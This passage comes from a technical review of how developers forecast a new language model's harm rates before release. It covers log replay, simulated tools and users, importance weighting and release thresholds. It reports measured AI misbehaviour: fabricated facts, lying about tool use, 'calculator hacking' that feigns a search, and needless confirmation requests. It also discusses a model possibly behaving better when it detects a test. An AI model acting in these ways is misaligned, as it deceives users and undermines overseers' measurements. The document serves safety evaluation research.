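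The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production measurements.

The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. The first is that each rate will stay the same as under the old model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. That test covers only disallowed content.

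### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Across the three forecast releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right for 84% of changes of that size. Each directional forecast compares a replay of the candidate with a replay of the old model, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

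Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. Across 60 pairings of a release with a kind of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay's predictions and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are reused as the prediction.

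The formal test for GPT-5.4 gives a similar result. It scores each forecast by how improbable the actual count would be if the forecast were correct. Replay scored better than the old rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average (p = 0.66). Replay scored better than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat the second result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

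A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average score. Without fabricated facts, replay would have beaten the old rates overall.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless requests for confirmation) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
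| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues explain the result partly by noting that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good estimate of the new one. Replay did better than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This split favours replay, because the first group contains only cases where assuming no change must be badly wrong. A developer can't pick out those cases before release.

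Weighted estimates tend to err towards the old model's rate, but replay can err in either direction. Of its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 was exact to the published precision.

### Where the errors came from

Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ responds to contexts from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ for the rate in $X$'s real deployment. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is then wrong by the factor

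$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old contexts. The second measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real product, since both of its terms use the same model and the same source of contexts. The two effects can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. A developer with a release threshold of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model at more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the production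 version, and they have since corrected it.

Developers can check for this kind of error before release by replaying the old model on its own contexts, because they already know its real rates. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But the same adjustment would have worsened the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing, so the replay is more useful for flagging possible errors than for correcting them.

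Old contexts were a smaller problem. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, which suggests replaying only the most recent traffic. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the week-to-week variation.

The estimate may also be wrong if the candidate detects that it is being tested and behaves unusually well. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

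### Simulating the candidate's tools

Replay is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of outside systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to measure.

Williams and colleagues instead use a second language model to produce the tool results. They give it four aids:

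- the original conversation, so that identical tool calls can get identical results
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 as the candidate. They gave a language model one real and one simulated version of each task and had it pick out the real one. Without the aids, it wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Realistic simulations can still give wrong misbehaviour rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks. The resulting rates were close to the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

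OpenAI has continued to use the method on coding agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

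The test also gives a rough idea of how much outdated contexts reduce accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended it to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so the sample contained few situations involving tools or longer tasks. A developer's own logs could have the same gap if people use a new model in new ways.

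Logged contexts can also be incomplete. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, which may draw on stored memories or past searches. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of responses without an account and in 35% with one. A replay that omits this stored information would test the candidate on different contexts from the ones users create.

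### Outcomes that only users can supply

Replay produces the new response but not the user's reaction to it, such as a rating or a decision to return the next day. The log has real reactions, but they can mislead if users chose which model to use. For example, someone who likes short answers may pick a concise model and rate it more highly than other people would.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources: a large log in which users chose the model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and replay. They prove that the experiment and replay are enough to determine how well each model would do. If $r^*(x,m)$ is the average outcome in the experiment for response $m$ in context $x$, the value of model $a$ in that context is

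$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{replay}(x,a)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

Replay supplies the responses, and the experiment supplies the rule for scoring them. The log only helps to estimate that rule more precisely.

The proof assumes that replay reproduces the model's real responses and that a user's hidden traits affect the response only through the context. These assumptions rule out multi-turn conversations. The proof also covers only models that took part in the experiment, so the developer would have to show the candidate to some users before the full release. Scores learnt from other models' responses might carry over, but only where those responses resemble the candidate's, so overlap is still required.

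Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the log. In one test, 20 models had summarised 48 news articles, and a language model had scored the summaries. The researchers drew artificial logs and experiments from this collection and used each method to recommend a model for each new article. The table shows how far the recommended model's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

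| Log records | Experimental records | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log appeared to help when the experiment had 20 records, but not when it had 200. Even the benefit at 20 is uncertain, because it is about as large as the difference between the experiment-only method's results, 0.0170 and 0.0140. That method ignores the log, so the difference is presumably random variation.

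When the researchers made the scoring closer to pass or fail, and so more like a harm label, the experiment-only method did better on average than the method that pooled both sources (0.0376 against 0.0423). A doubly robust correction nearly doubled the experiment-only method's error in estimating each model's overall score, from 0.084 to 0.161, because the experiments were too small to estimate the correction well.

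In a second test, on software repairs, the best method depended on how much weight the outcome measure placed on a repair working rather than being tidy. Both tests used artificial logs, so they don't measure how much bias a real log would add.

### Later turns

A logged context contains the old model's earlier replies, and the conversation might have gone differently if the candidate had written them. Williams and colleagues replay only one response per context, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat, but what happens after each response matters much more for a customer-service or web-browsing agent.

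One solution is to simulate the user. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its support agents on simulated customers, who react to each reply. For four deployed versions of one agent, they compared 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones, and the average scores were highly correlated. Four versions are too few to show that the simulation predicts rates accurately.

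Nubank uses the simulation for screening and live tests for the final measurement. It chose a replacement model after more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different models and settings. In the live test, the share of cases resolved without human help rose by 8.82 percentage points.

Another approach is to learn a simulator from the log. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict what an agent will see after each action. The model represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers and generates the next one by gradually removing noise from random values. The candidate chooses an action, the simulator generates the result, and the two alternate until the task ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many such runs.

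Liu and colleagues tested the simulator on four benchmarks covering question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The importance weights for whole tasks spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which made weighting useless. In each of six comparisons, the team ranked several versions of an agent by estimated performance and checked the order against real runs. The average rank correlation was 0.82 for the simulator and −0.61 for the raw weighted estimate.

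This was a fairly easy test of ranking. The researchers made most of the versions by replacing between none and all of an agent's actions with random ones. Five of the six comparisons had only five versions each, and the correlation was not statistically significant in three of the six. The researchers also didn't test whether the estimated values were accurate, which a developer with a release threshold needs to know.

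### Failures too rare to appear

Replay can only measure failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI puts this limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. If 200,000 replayed responses contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

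Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky contexts more often and then correcting for the imbalance. The correction brings weights back, but these weights apply to contexts, and the developer chooses them. Suppose the log has $N$ contexts and the developer has a quick way to flag risky ones. A share $\varepsilon$ of the replays uses contexts drawn uniformly from the whole log, and the rest uses a distribution $s(x)$ concentrated on flagged contexts. Each context should count equally, so its weight is

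$$w(x) = \frac{1/N}{\varepsilon/N + (1-\varepsilon)\,s(x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

No model's probabilities enter this formula. The developer knows every weight exactly, and with $\varepsilon = 1/2$ no weight can exceed 2.

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 responses are harmful, and 90% of these harmful responses occur in the 1% of contexts that the developer flags. The developer replays 100,000 contexts, drawing half from the whole log and half from the flagged contexts.

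| Contexts | Share of the log | Share of replays | Weight | Harm rate | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 50.5% | 0.0198 | 0.9% | about 455 |
| Not flagged | 99% | 49.5% | 2 | 0.001% | 0.5 |

The standard deviation of the estimate is 1.5 per 100,000, compared with 3.2 for 100,000 uniformly drawn contexts. Uniform sampling would need about 460,000 replays to be as precise. If the flags were useless, the variance would at most double, because no weight is above 2.

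Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the contexts without a flag. About 60% of such samples would contain no harmful response from these contexts, and the estimate would then leave out the tenth of the harm that occurs in them. Oversampling also can't help with situations missing from the log, such as the use of a tool introduced with the new model.

A failure can also be rare within a single context. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable response. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. One replay per context still gives the right average rate, but it reveals little about the risk in any particular context.

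Angell and colleagues estimate that risk by altering the candidate's internal activations to make a version that complies more readily, then applying importance weights to that version's responses. They don't use responses from an old model's log, which is usually a poor source for this purpose because the developer trained the old model to avoid the harm.

They also limit the weights by mixing the candidate's probabilities into the distribution used to sample each token, and by switching back to the unaltered candidate after a set number of tokens. With an equal mixture and a switch after 10 tokens, no weight can exceed $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

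## Which way the error runs when the outcome is a rare harm

The developer releases a candidate model only if its estimated harm rate is at or below a release threshold. Releasing a model whose true rate is above the threshold exposes users to harm, while blocking one whose true rate is below it delays a useful product. These mistakes are rarely equally serious, so the developer needs to know whether an estimate is more likely to be too low or too high.

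### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a wrong release costs $R$ times as much as a wrong block, and the developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that the true rate exceeds the threshold. Releasing has an expected cost of $pR$ and blocking has an expected cost of $1-p$, so releasing is cheaper only if

$$p < \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a wrong release and a wrong block are equally bad, the limit on $p$ is 1/2. It falls to 0.091 if a wrong release is 10 times as bad as a wrong block, and to 0.048 if it is 20 times as bad. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) uses the same three limits in a test of language models that accept or reject code changes. At a ratio of 20, the rule nearly amounts to requiring a 95% upper limit on the harm rate to be below the release threshold.

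Stricter rules also block more good releases. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) reports this trade-off for systems that generate answers, check them and decide when to release one. An aggressive rule released an answer on 99% of 148 feasible tasks, but on 2 of 30 infeasible ones. A more cautious rule made no wrong releases but released an answer on only 77% of the feasible tasks. Because there were only 30 infeasible tasks, the cautious rule's true rate of wrong releases could still be nearly 10%.

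Most research on importance weights evaluates estimates by mean squared error, which penalises overestimating a harm rate more than underestimating it by the same factor, even though underestimating is more dangerous. If the true harm rate is $q$, an estimate ten times too high has a squared error of $81q^2$, while one ten times too low has a squared error of $0.81q^2$. An estimate of zero has a squared error of $q^2$, however serious the harm.

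Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure of error that lets the developer choose the balance. For an estimate $p$ of a true rate $q$, its basic form is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,t^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives half the squared error. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty is the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, the penalty for the low estimate is about 4.8 times as large. The full version replaces $t^{-\alpha}$ with $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, so that the penalty for an estimate of zero is large but finite.

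### Truncation is cautious about benefits but not about harms

Truncation lowers the estimated average of any outcome that can't be negative. The developer is therefore unlikely to overrate the candidate on a benefit, such as solving the user's problem, but an estimate of harm will make the candidate look safer than it is.

Much of the literature describes reducing large weights as pessimistic, because the outcomes it studies are rewards. For example, Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a constant $\gamma$ to the old policy's probability:

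$$\hat V_\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)+\gamma}\,y_i$$

This pulls the estimate towards zero, which they interpret as pessimistic because rewards are never negative. They recommend a $\gamma$ of about 0.019 for a single policy, 10,000 records and 95% confidence. In the worked example, this reduces the weight of the harmful response C from 100 to about 0.5. If the developer applied the formula to the harm label, the estimate would average 0.005%, which is half the old model's rate and about 1/200 of the candidate's.

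Sakhi and colleagues state that their upper bounds require costs that are zero or negative. A harm label of 0 or 1 doesn't meet this condition, but the label minus one does.

The downward bias is largest when a harm has become more common. Dividing the candidate's harm rate by the old model's gives the average weight of harmful responses in the log:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w \mid \text{harmful}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,y]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[y]} = \frac{V_{\text{new}}}{V_{\text{old}}}$$

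A hundredfold rise in harm therefore means that the harmful records have an average weight of 100. Capping the weights at $\tau$ limits the estimate to $\tau$ times the harm rate in the log, so with a cap of 10 the estimate can't show more than a tenfold rise. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem because their altered model produces harmful responses more often than the model they evaluate, so those responses tend to have weights below one.

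### Estimating the harmless responses instead

The developer can reverse the direction of the bias by applying truncation to the harmless responses and subtracting the result from one:

$$\hat V_{\text{up}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w_i,\tau)\,(1-y_i)$$

Truncation makes the harmless share too low on average, so the harm estimate is too high. On average, $\hat V_{\text{up}}$ equals the upper end of the missing-mass interval.

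In the worked example with a cap of 10, this gives the correct rate of 1.0%, while truncating the harmful outcomes directly gives 0.1%. The new estimate also varies less from log to log than the raw one, because it doesn't depend on how often C appears. However, it counts all responses missing from the log as harmful, whether or not they are.

The method fails with self-normalised weights, because

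$$1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i(1-y_i)}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The developer gets the same number either way. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) proves a related result for rules that choose medical treatments. Adding a constant to every outcome can change which rule looks best with raw weights, but not with self-normalised ones.

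### Self-normalised estimates move towards the old rate

Truncating self-normalised weights pulls the estimate towards the old model's harm rate. If the threshold is below the smallest weight, every record gets the same truncated weight, and the estimate is the plain average of the logged outcomes.

The table shows this in the worked example, where the old model's harm rate is 0.01% and the candidate's is 1%. The figures are the values each method approaches in a large log.

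| Threshold | Truncated harm estimate | One minus truncated harmless estimate | Self-normalised truncated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.020% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 50% | 0.010% |

The bias depends on what truncation removes. Let $m$ be the missing mass and $h$ the share of it that is harmful. In a large log with full overlap, the self-normalised estimate approaches

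$$V - \frac{m\,(h-V)}{1-m}$$

Ionides gives an approximate version of this formula. The estimate is too low when $h$ exceeds $V$ and too high when $h$ is below it.

A pull towards the old model's rate overstates the harm from a safer candidate, which is a cautious error, but it hides any new harmful behaviour the candidate has learnt. The method is therefore biased towards finding no change, and it is least reliable when the candidate's behaviour has changed.

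This can look like good performance if most rates barely change between models, as Williams and colleagues found when they used GPT-5.2's rates to forecast GPT-5.4's.

### Pareto smoothing reduces the bias but has no fixed direction

Pareto smoothing adds a correction to an estimate capped at $u$, the largest weight outside the tail. If $\tilde w_i$ is a smoothed weight, Vehtari and colleagues write the raw form as

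$$\hat V_{\text{PS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w_i,u)\,y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{tail}} (\tilde w_i-u)\,y_i$$

For a harm label, the correction is never negative. It adds back some of the estimated harm that capping the weights at $u$ would remove, so smoothing usually reduces the downward bias. But the correction can be too large or too small, depending on the fitted curve.

The correction also depends on which records are harmful. In the log of 25 records used to illustrate the algorithm, smoothing lowers the self-normalised harm estimate when only the record with the largest weight is harmful. When only the record with the weight of 2.3 is harmful, smoothing raises the estimate from 8.6% to 10.1%.

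If none of the records in the tail is harmful, the correction does not raise the harm estimate. In the self-normalised form, it makes the estimate lower than a cap at $u$ would, because it still increases the sum of the weights. This is likely to happen when the old model almost never produced the harm.

Vehtari and colleagues find that when $k$ is well above 0.5, smoothing leaves the average weight too low by on the order of $n^{k-1}$. For a million records and $k = 0.7$, this is about 1.6%. Such an error matters little for an outcome that occurs half the time, but it could be many times the rate of a rare harm.

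### Comparing the margin with actual harm rates

If a developer truncates the weights and adds the mass that truncation removed as a margin, the estimate errs toward overstating the rate of harm. The tail of the weights determines whether the margin is narrow enough to be useful.

For a concrete case, suppose the weights follow an exact Pareto distribution with a mean of one. Vehtari and colleagues' exponential test case has this property, and its smallest weight is $1-k$. The share of weights above $t$ is then $\big((1-k)/t\big)^{1/k}$. The missing mass is the average amount by which weights exceed the threshold, which is the integral of this share from $\tau$ upwards:

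$$\int_\tau^\infty \left(\frac{1-k}{t}\right)^{1/k}dt = k\left(\frac{1-k}{\tau}\right)^{1/k-1}$$

For a million records, the square-root rule sets the threshold at 1,000. At $k = 0.7$, the missing mass is $0.7 \times 0.0003^{0.43}$, or about 2.2%. The table compares this with a harm rate of 35 per 100,000, roughly the rate of calculator hacking after GPT-5.4's release. At a million responses a day, that would be about 350 cases daily.

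| Tail index $k$ | Missing mass per 100,000 responses | Missing mass divided by the harm rate | Standard deviation of the measured missing mass, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 | about 47 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.7 | about 175 |
| 0.6 | about 330 | 9 | about 340 |
| 0.7 | about 2,160 | 62 | about 560 |

At $k = 0.3$, truncation removes almost nothing. At $k = 0.5$, the margin is nearly as large as the harm rate, and at $k = 0.7$ it is about 60 times as large. In that last case, if one in 62 of the removed responses were harmful, truncation would miss 35 cases per 100,000. All three values pass the usual $\hat k$ check for a log of this size, although 0.7 is at the limit.

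Reducing the margin to 35 per 100,000 at $k = 0.7$ would require a threshold of about 15 million. Under the square-root rule, the log would have to contain about 230 trillion records. A threshold of $n^k$ rises faster, but the log would still have to contain about 18 billion.

The last column of the table shows a further problem. The developer has to measure the missing mass from the log, and the measurement varies with all the weights, including those of harmless responses. Even at $k = 0.3$, where the margin is negligible, a 95% allowance for this variation adds about 78 per 100,000 to the upper limit. Reducing the allowance to 10 per 100,000 would take about 61 million records.

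The developer could measure the missing mass more precisely by generating responses from the candidate. It would record $1-\tau/w$ for each response whose weight $w$ is above the threshold $\tau$, and zero for every other response. The average of these values is the missing mass, and calculating it requires no harm labels. But a developer who has generated the responses could also grade them, which would make this a replay.

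### When to use an upper limit and when to use a best estimate

Researchers who favour pessimistic bounds would have the developer use the upper limit and accept that it will sometimes block a safe model. In the worked example, the candidate's true harm rate is 1%, so the developer should block it if the release threshold is 0.5% and release it if the threshold is 1.5%. The table shows how often four rules would release it, based on logs of 10,000 records.

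| What the developer compares with the threshold | Releases at a threshold of 0.5% (wrong) | Releases at a threshold of 1.5% (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate truncated at 10 | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Raw estimate | 37% | 74% |
| One minus the truncated harmless estimate | 5% | 95% |
| 95% upper limit from the same estimate | under 0.1% | 50% |

A developer who relies on the truncated harm estimate will release the candidate almost every time, whether or not it should be released. Using the upper limit, which adds an allowance to the estimate, almost never leads to a wrong release, but it blocks half of the candidates that should be released. If the developer faces these two thresholds equally often, the upper limit becomes the better rule once a wrong release is about nine times as bad as a wrong block. When the two errors are equally bad, the truncated estimate is much better.

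Supporters of smoothing can reply that the upper limit is often too high to guide any decision. With a million records and $k = 0.7$, it would typically exceed 2% even if the candidate never caused harm. A developer with a release threshold of 0.1% would then block almost every candidate and learn nothing about which was safer.

Published bounds can have the same weakness. Sakhi and colleagues tested the bound from *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* on rewards. With 256 or 512 records, it guaranteed only that the average reward was at least zero, which was already known. With 16,384 records, it was still 26% away from the true value. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that an excessive adjustment can outweigh the data and even favour policies that have never earned a reward over policies that have.

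A best estimate is more useful for comparing similar candidates, such as successive versions from one training run. Ionides notes that bias matters less if it changes slowly across the candidates, because it then has little effect on their ranking. Smoothing or truncation can therefore help the developer choose which version to test further. A best estimate is also reasonable for a mild harm that the developer can detect and correct soon after release, such as needless requests for confirmation. In both cases, the log must contain enough examples of the behaviour.

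Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on how they penalized errors. They estimated the probability, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, that small language models would produce a particular token. When they penalized over- and underestimates about equally, their own low-bias method was better on two of three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalized underestimates much more, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks, and that the low-bias method suits uses where false alarms are harmful.

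For a severe or irreversible harm, the developer should use the upper limit, even if it is too high to allow a release. Replacing it with a smoothed estimate would make release more likely without adding evidence about the responses missing from the log. The developer would need to get that evidence from another source, such as replay.

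## Whether successive language models overlap enough

The worked example had only three kinds of response, and no weight exceeded 100. A real response can be hundreds of tokens long, and its weight is a product with one factor per token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

Here $a_t$ is token $t$ and $a_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The average of $\ln w$ over the candidate's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the two models, measured in nats. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token means the candidate typically gives its own tokens about 1% more probability than the old model does. Over 500 tokens, that adds up to 5 nats.

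### How quickly the weights collapse

A sum of many small, nearly independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution. Suppose $\ln w$ does so exactly, with variance $s^2$. Because the weights average one, the mean of $\ln w$ must be $-s^2/2$ in the old model's log and $+s^2/2$ among the candidate's responses, so $D = s^2/2$. The average squared weight is $e^{s^2}$, and the effective sample size of $n$ records is about

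$$\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]} = n\,e^{-s^2} = n\,e^{-2D}$$

At 5 nats, a million records are worth $1{,}000{,}000 \times e^{-10}$, or about 45 effective observations.

The table gives results for other divergences, with a million records and 500-token responses. The missing mass is calculated at a threshold of 1,000, as set by the square-root rule. The last column is for the raw estimate of a harm rate of 35 per 100,000, assuming that harmful responses have the same spread of weights as the others.

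| Divergence per token (nats) | Total divergence (nats) | Effective sample size | Missing mass | Standard deviation as a share of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | about 368,000 | almost 0 | 9% |
| 0.004 | 2 | about 18,000 | 0.3% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 5 | about 45 | 19% | 790% |
| 0.02 | 10 | less than 1 | 68% | over 100,000% |

For a log of this size, $\hat k$ would reach its usual limit of 0.7 at a total divergence of roughly 3 nats. Estimating the rate of a rare harm requires a much smaller divergence. At 2 nats, the standard deviation of the estimate is 39% of the harm rate, whereas sampling a million responses from the candidate itself would reduce it to 5%.

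Overlap depends as much on the length of the responses as on the difference between the models. If the models diverge by 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence is 0.5 nats for a 50-token reply and 10 nats for a 1,000-token reply.

### The sample size that theory requires

The rule that a plain weighted average needs roughly $e^D$ records comes from *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015; journal version 2018). The margin around this figure depends on how much $\ln w$ varies among the candidate's responses. When $D$ is 5 nats, $e^D$ is about 148 and the standard deviation of $\ln w$ is about 3.2, so one standard deviation either way gives a range from 6 to 3,500 records. If the log has far fewer than $e^D$ records, its average weight will usually be well below one.

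This seems to conflict with the table, where one effective observation requires about 22,000 records at 5 nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the difference. The effective sample size depends on the squared weights, so a few enormous weights dominate it. The divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of those few. The quantity $e^D$ is never larger than the average squared weight, and it can be smaller by any factor.

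In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the records are sets of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. $e^D$ is about 3,700, but the average squared weight is about 2.8 million.

A developer can treat $e^D$ as the size below which a log is usually useless. Most larger logs give a reasonable estimate of a common outcome, but an occasional one contains a huge weight and gives a very poor estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis intended their theorem to locate this threshold, not to give tight error bounds.

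A rare harm needs more records, because the error must be small compared with the harm rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then the one between the candidate's harmful responses and the old model's full range of responses. Writing $V$ for the candidate's harm rate, the required size is roughly

$$e^{D_{\text{harm}}} = \frac{1}{V}\,\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ln w \mid \text{harmful}]\big)$$

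In the worked example, this log size is $100/0.01 = 10{,}000$ responses, which include one harmful response on average. For a harm rate of 35 per 100,000 and a typical weight of 148 among the candidate's harmful responses, it is about 420,000.

In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace this approximate threshold with an exact condition. One harmful record of weight $w$ adds $w/n$ to the estimate, which is a share $w/(nV)$ of the true rate $V$. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to one if and only if this share shrinks to zero for typical harmful responses drawn from the candidate.

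They also prove that if the old model produces the harm far less often than the candidate does, there are sample sizes at which sampling directly from the candidate works and weighting the old model's logs fails. A developer checking for new harmful behaviour faces this situation.

### Measured differences between model versions

No one appears to have published a measurement of the divergence between two successive deployed models. The closest evidence comes from comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Many releases probably involve larger changes, such as a new base model. A release may also use a different set of tokens, and then the developer can't compare the two models token by token.

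*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The team calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in the trained versions' answers to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed the probabilities at many more positions.

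A few large changes can remove as much overlap as many small ones. If 490 of 500 tokens have no divergence and the other 10 have 0.5 nats each, the total is 5 nats, the same as if all 500 had 0.01 nats each. Those few positions can also determine the outcome. In one experiment, inserting a small share of a trained model's token choices into the base model's answers recovered the gains from training.

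*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a more encouraging figure, with some fine-tuned models staying within about 0.004 nats per token of the original from the eighth position onwards. That adds up to about 2 nats over 500 tokens, which might be low enough to estimate how often a common outcome occurs. Over 4,096 tokens it would be about 16.4 nats, and $e^D$ would be about 13 million. The original model's logs may therefore be unusable for estimating the behaviour of even a lightly fine-tuned model if it reasons at length before answering.

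How far a model diverges from its base model can depend heavily on the training method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a divergence at the first generated token of 0.0064 nats for one fine-tuning method and 0.95 nats for supervised fine-tuning. The base model began its responses with the same token 99.9% of the time, so the low figure is little evidence about later tokens. The high figure is the contribution of just one token to the divergence over the whole response.

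Reinforcement learning also provides evidence about models that are only a few training updates apart. To save time, many systems generate responses with one copy of a model while training another copy on them. The generating copy falls behind the copy being trained, and importance weights correct for the difference.

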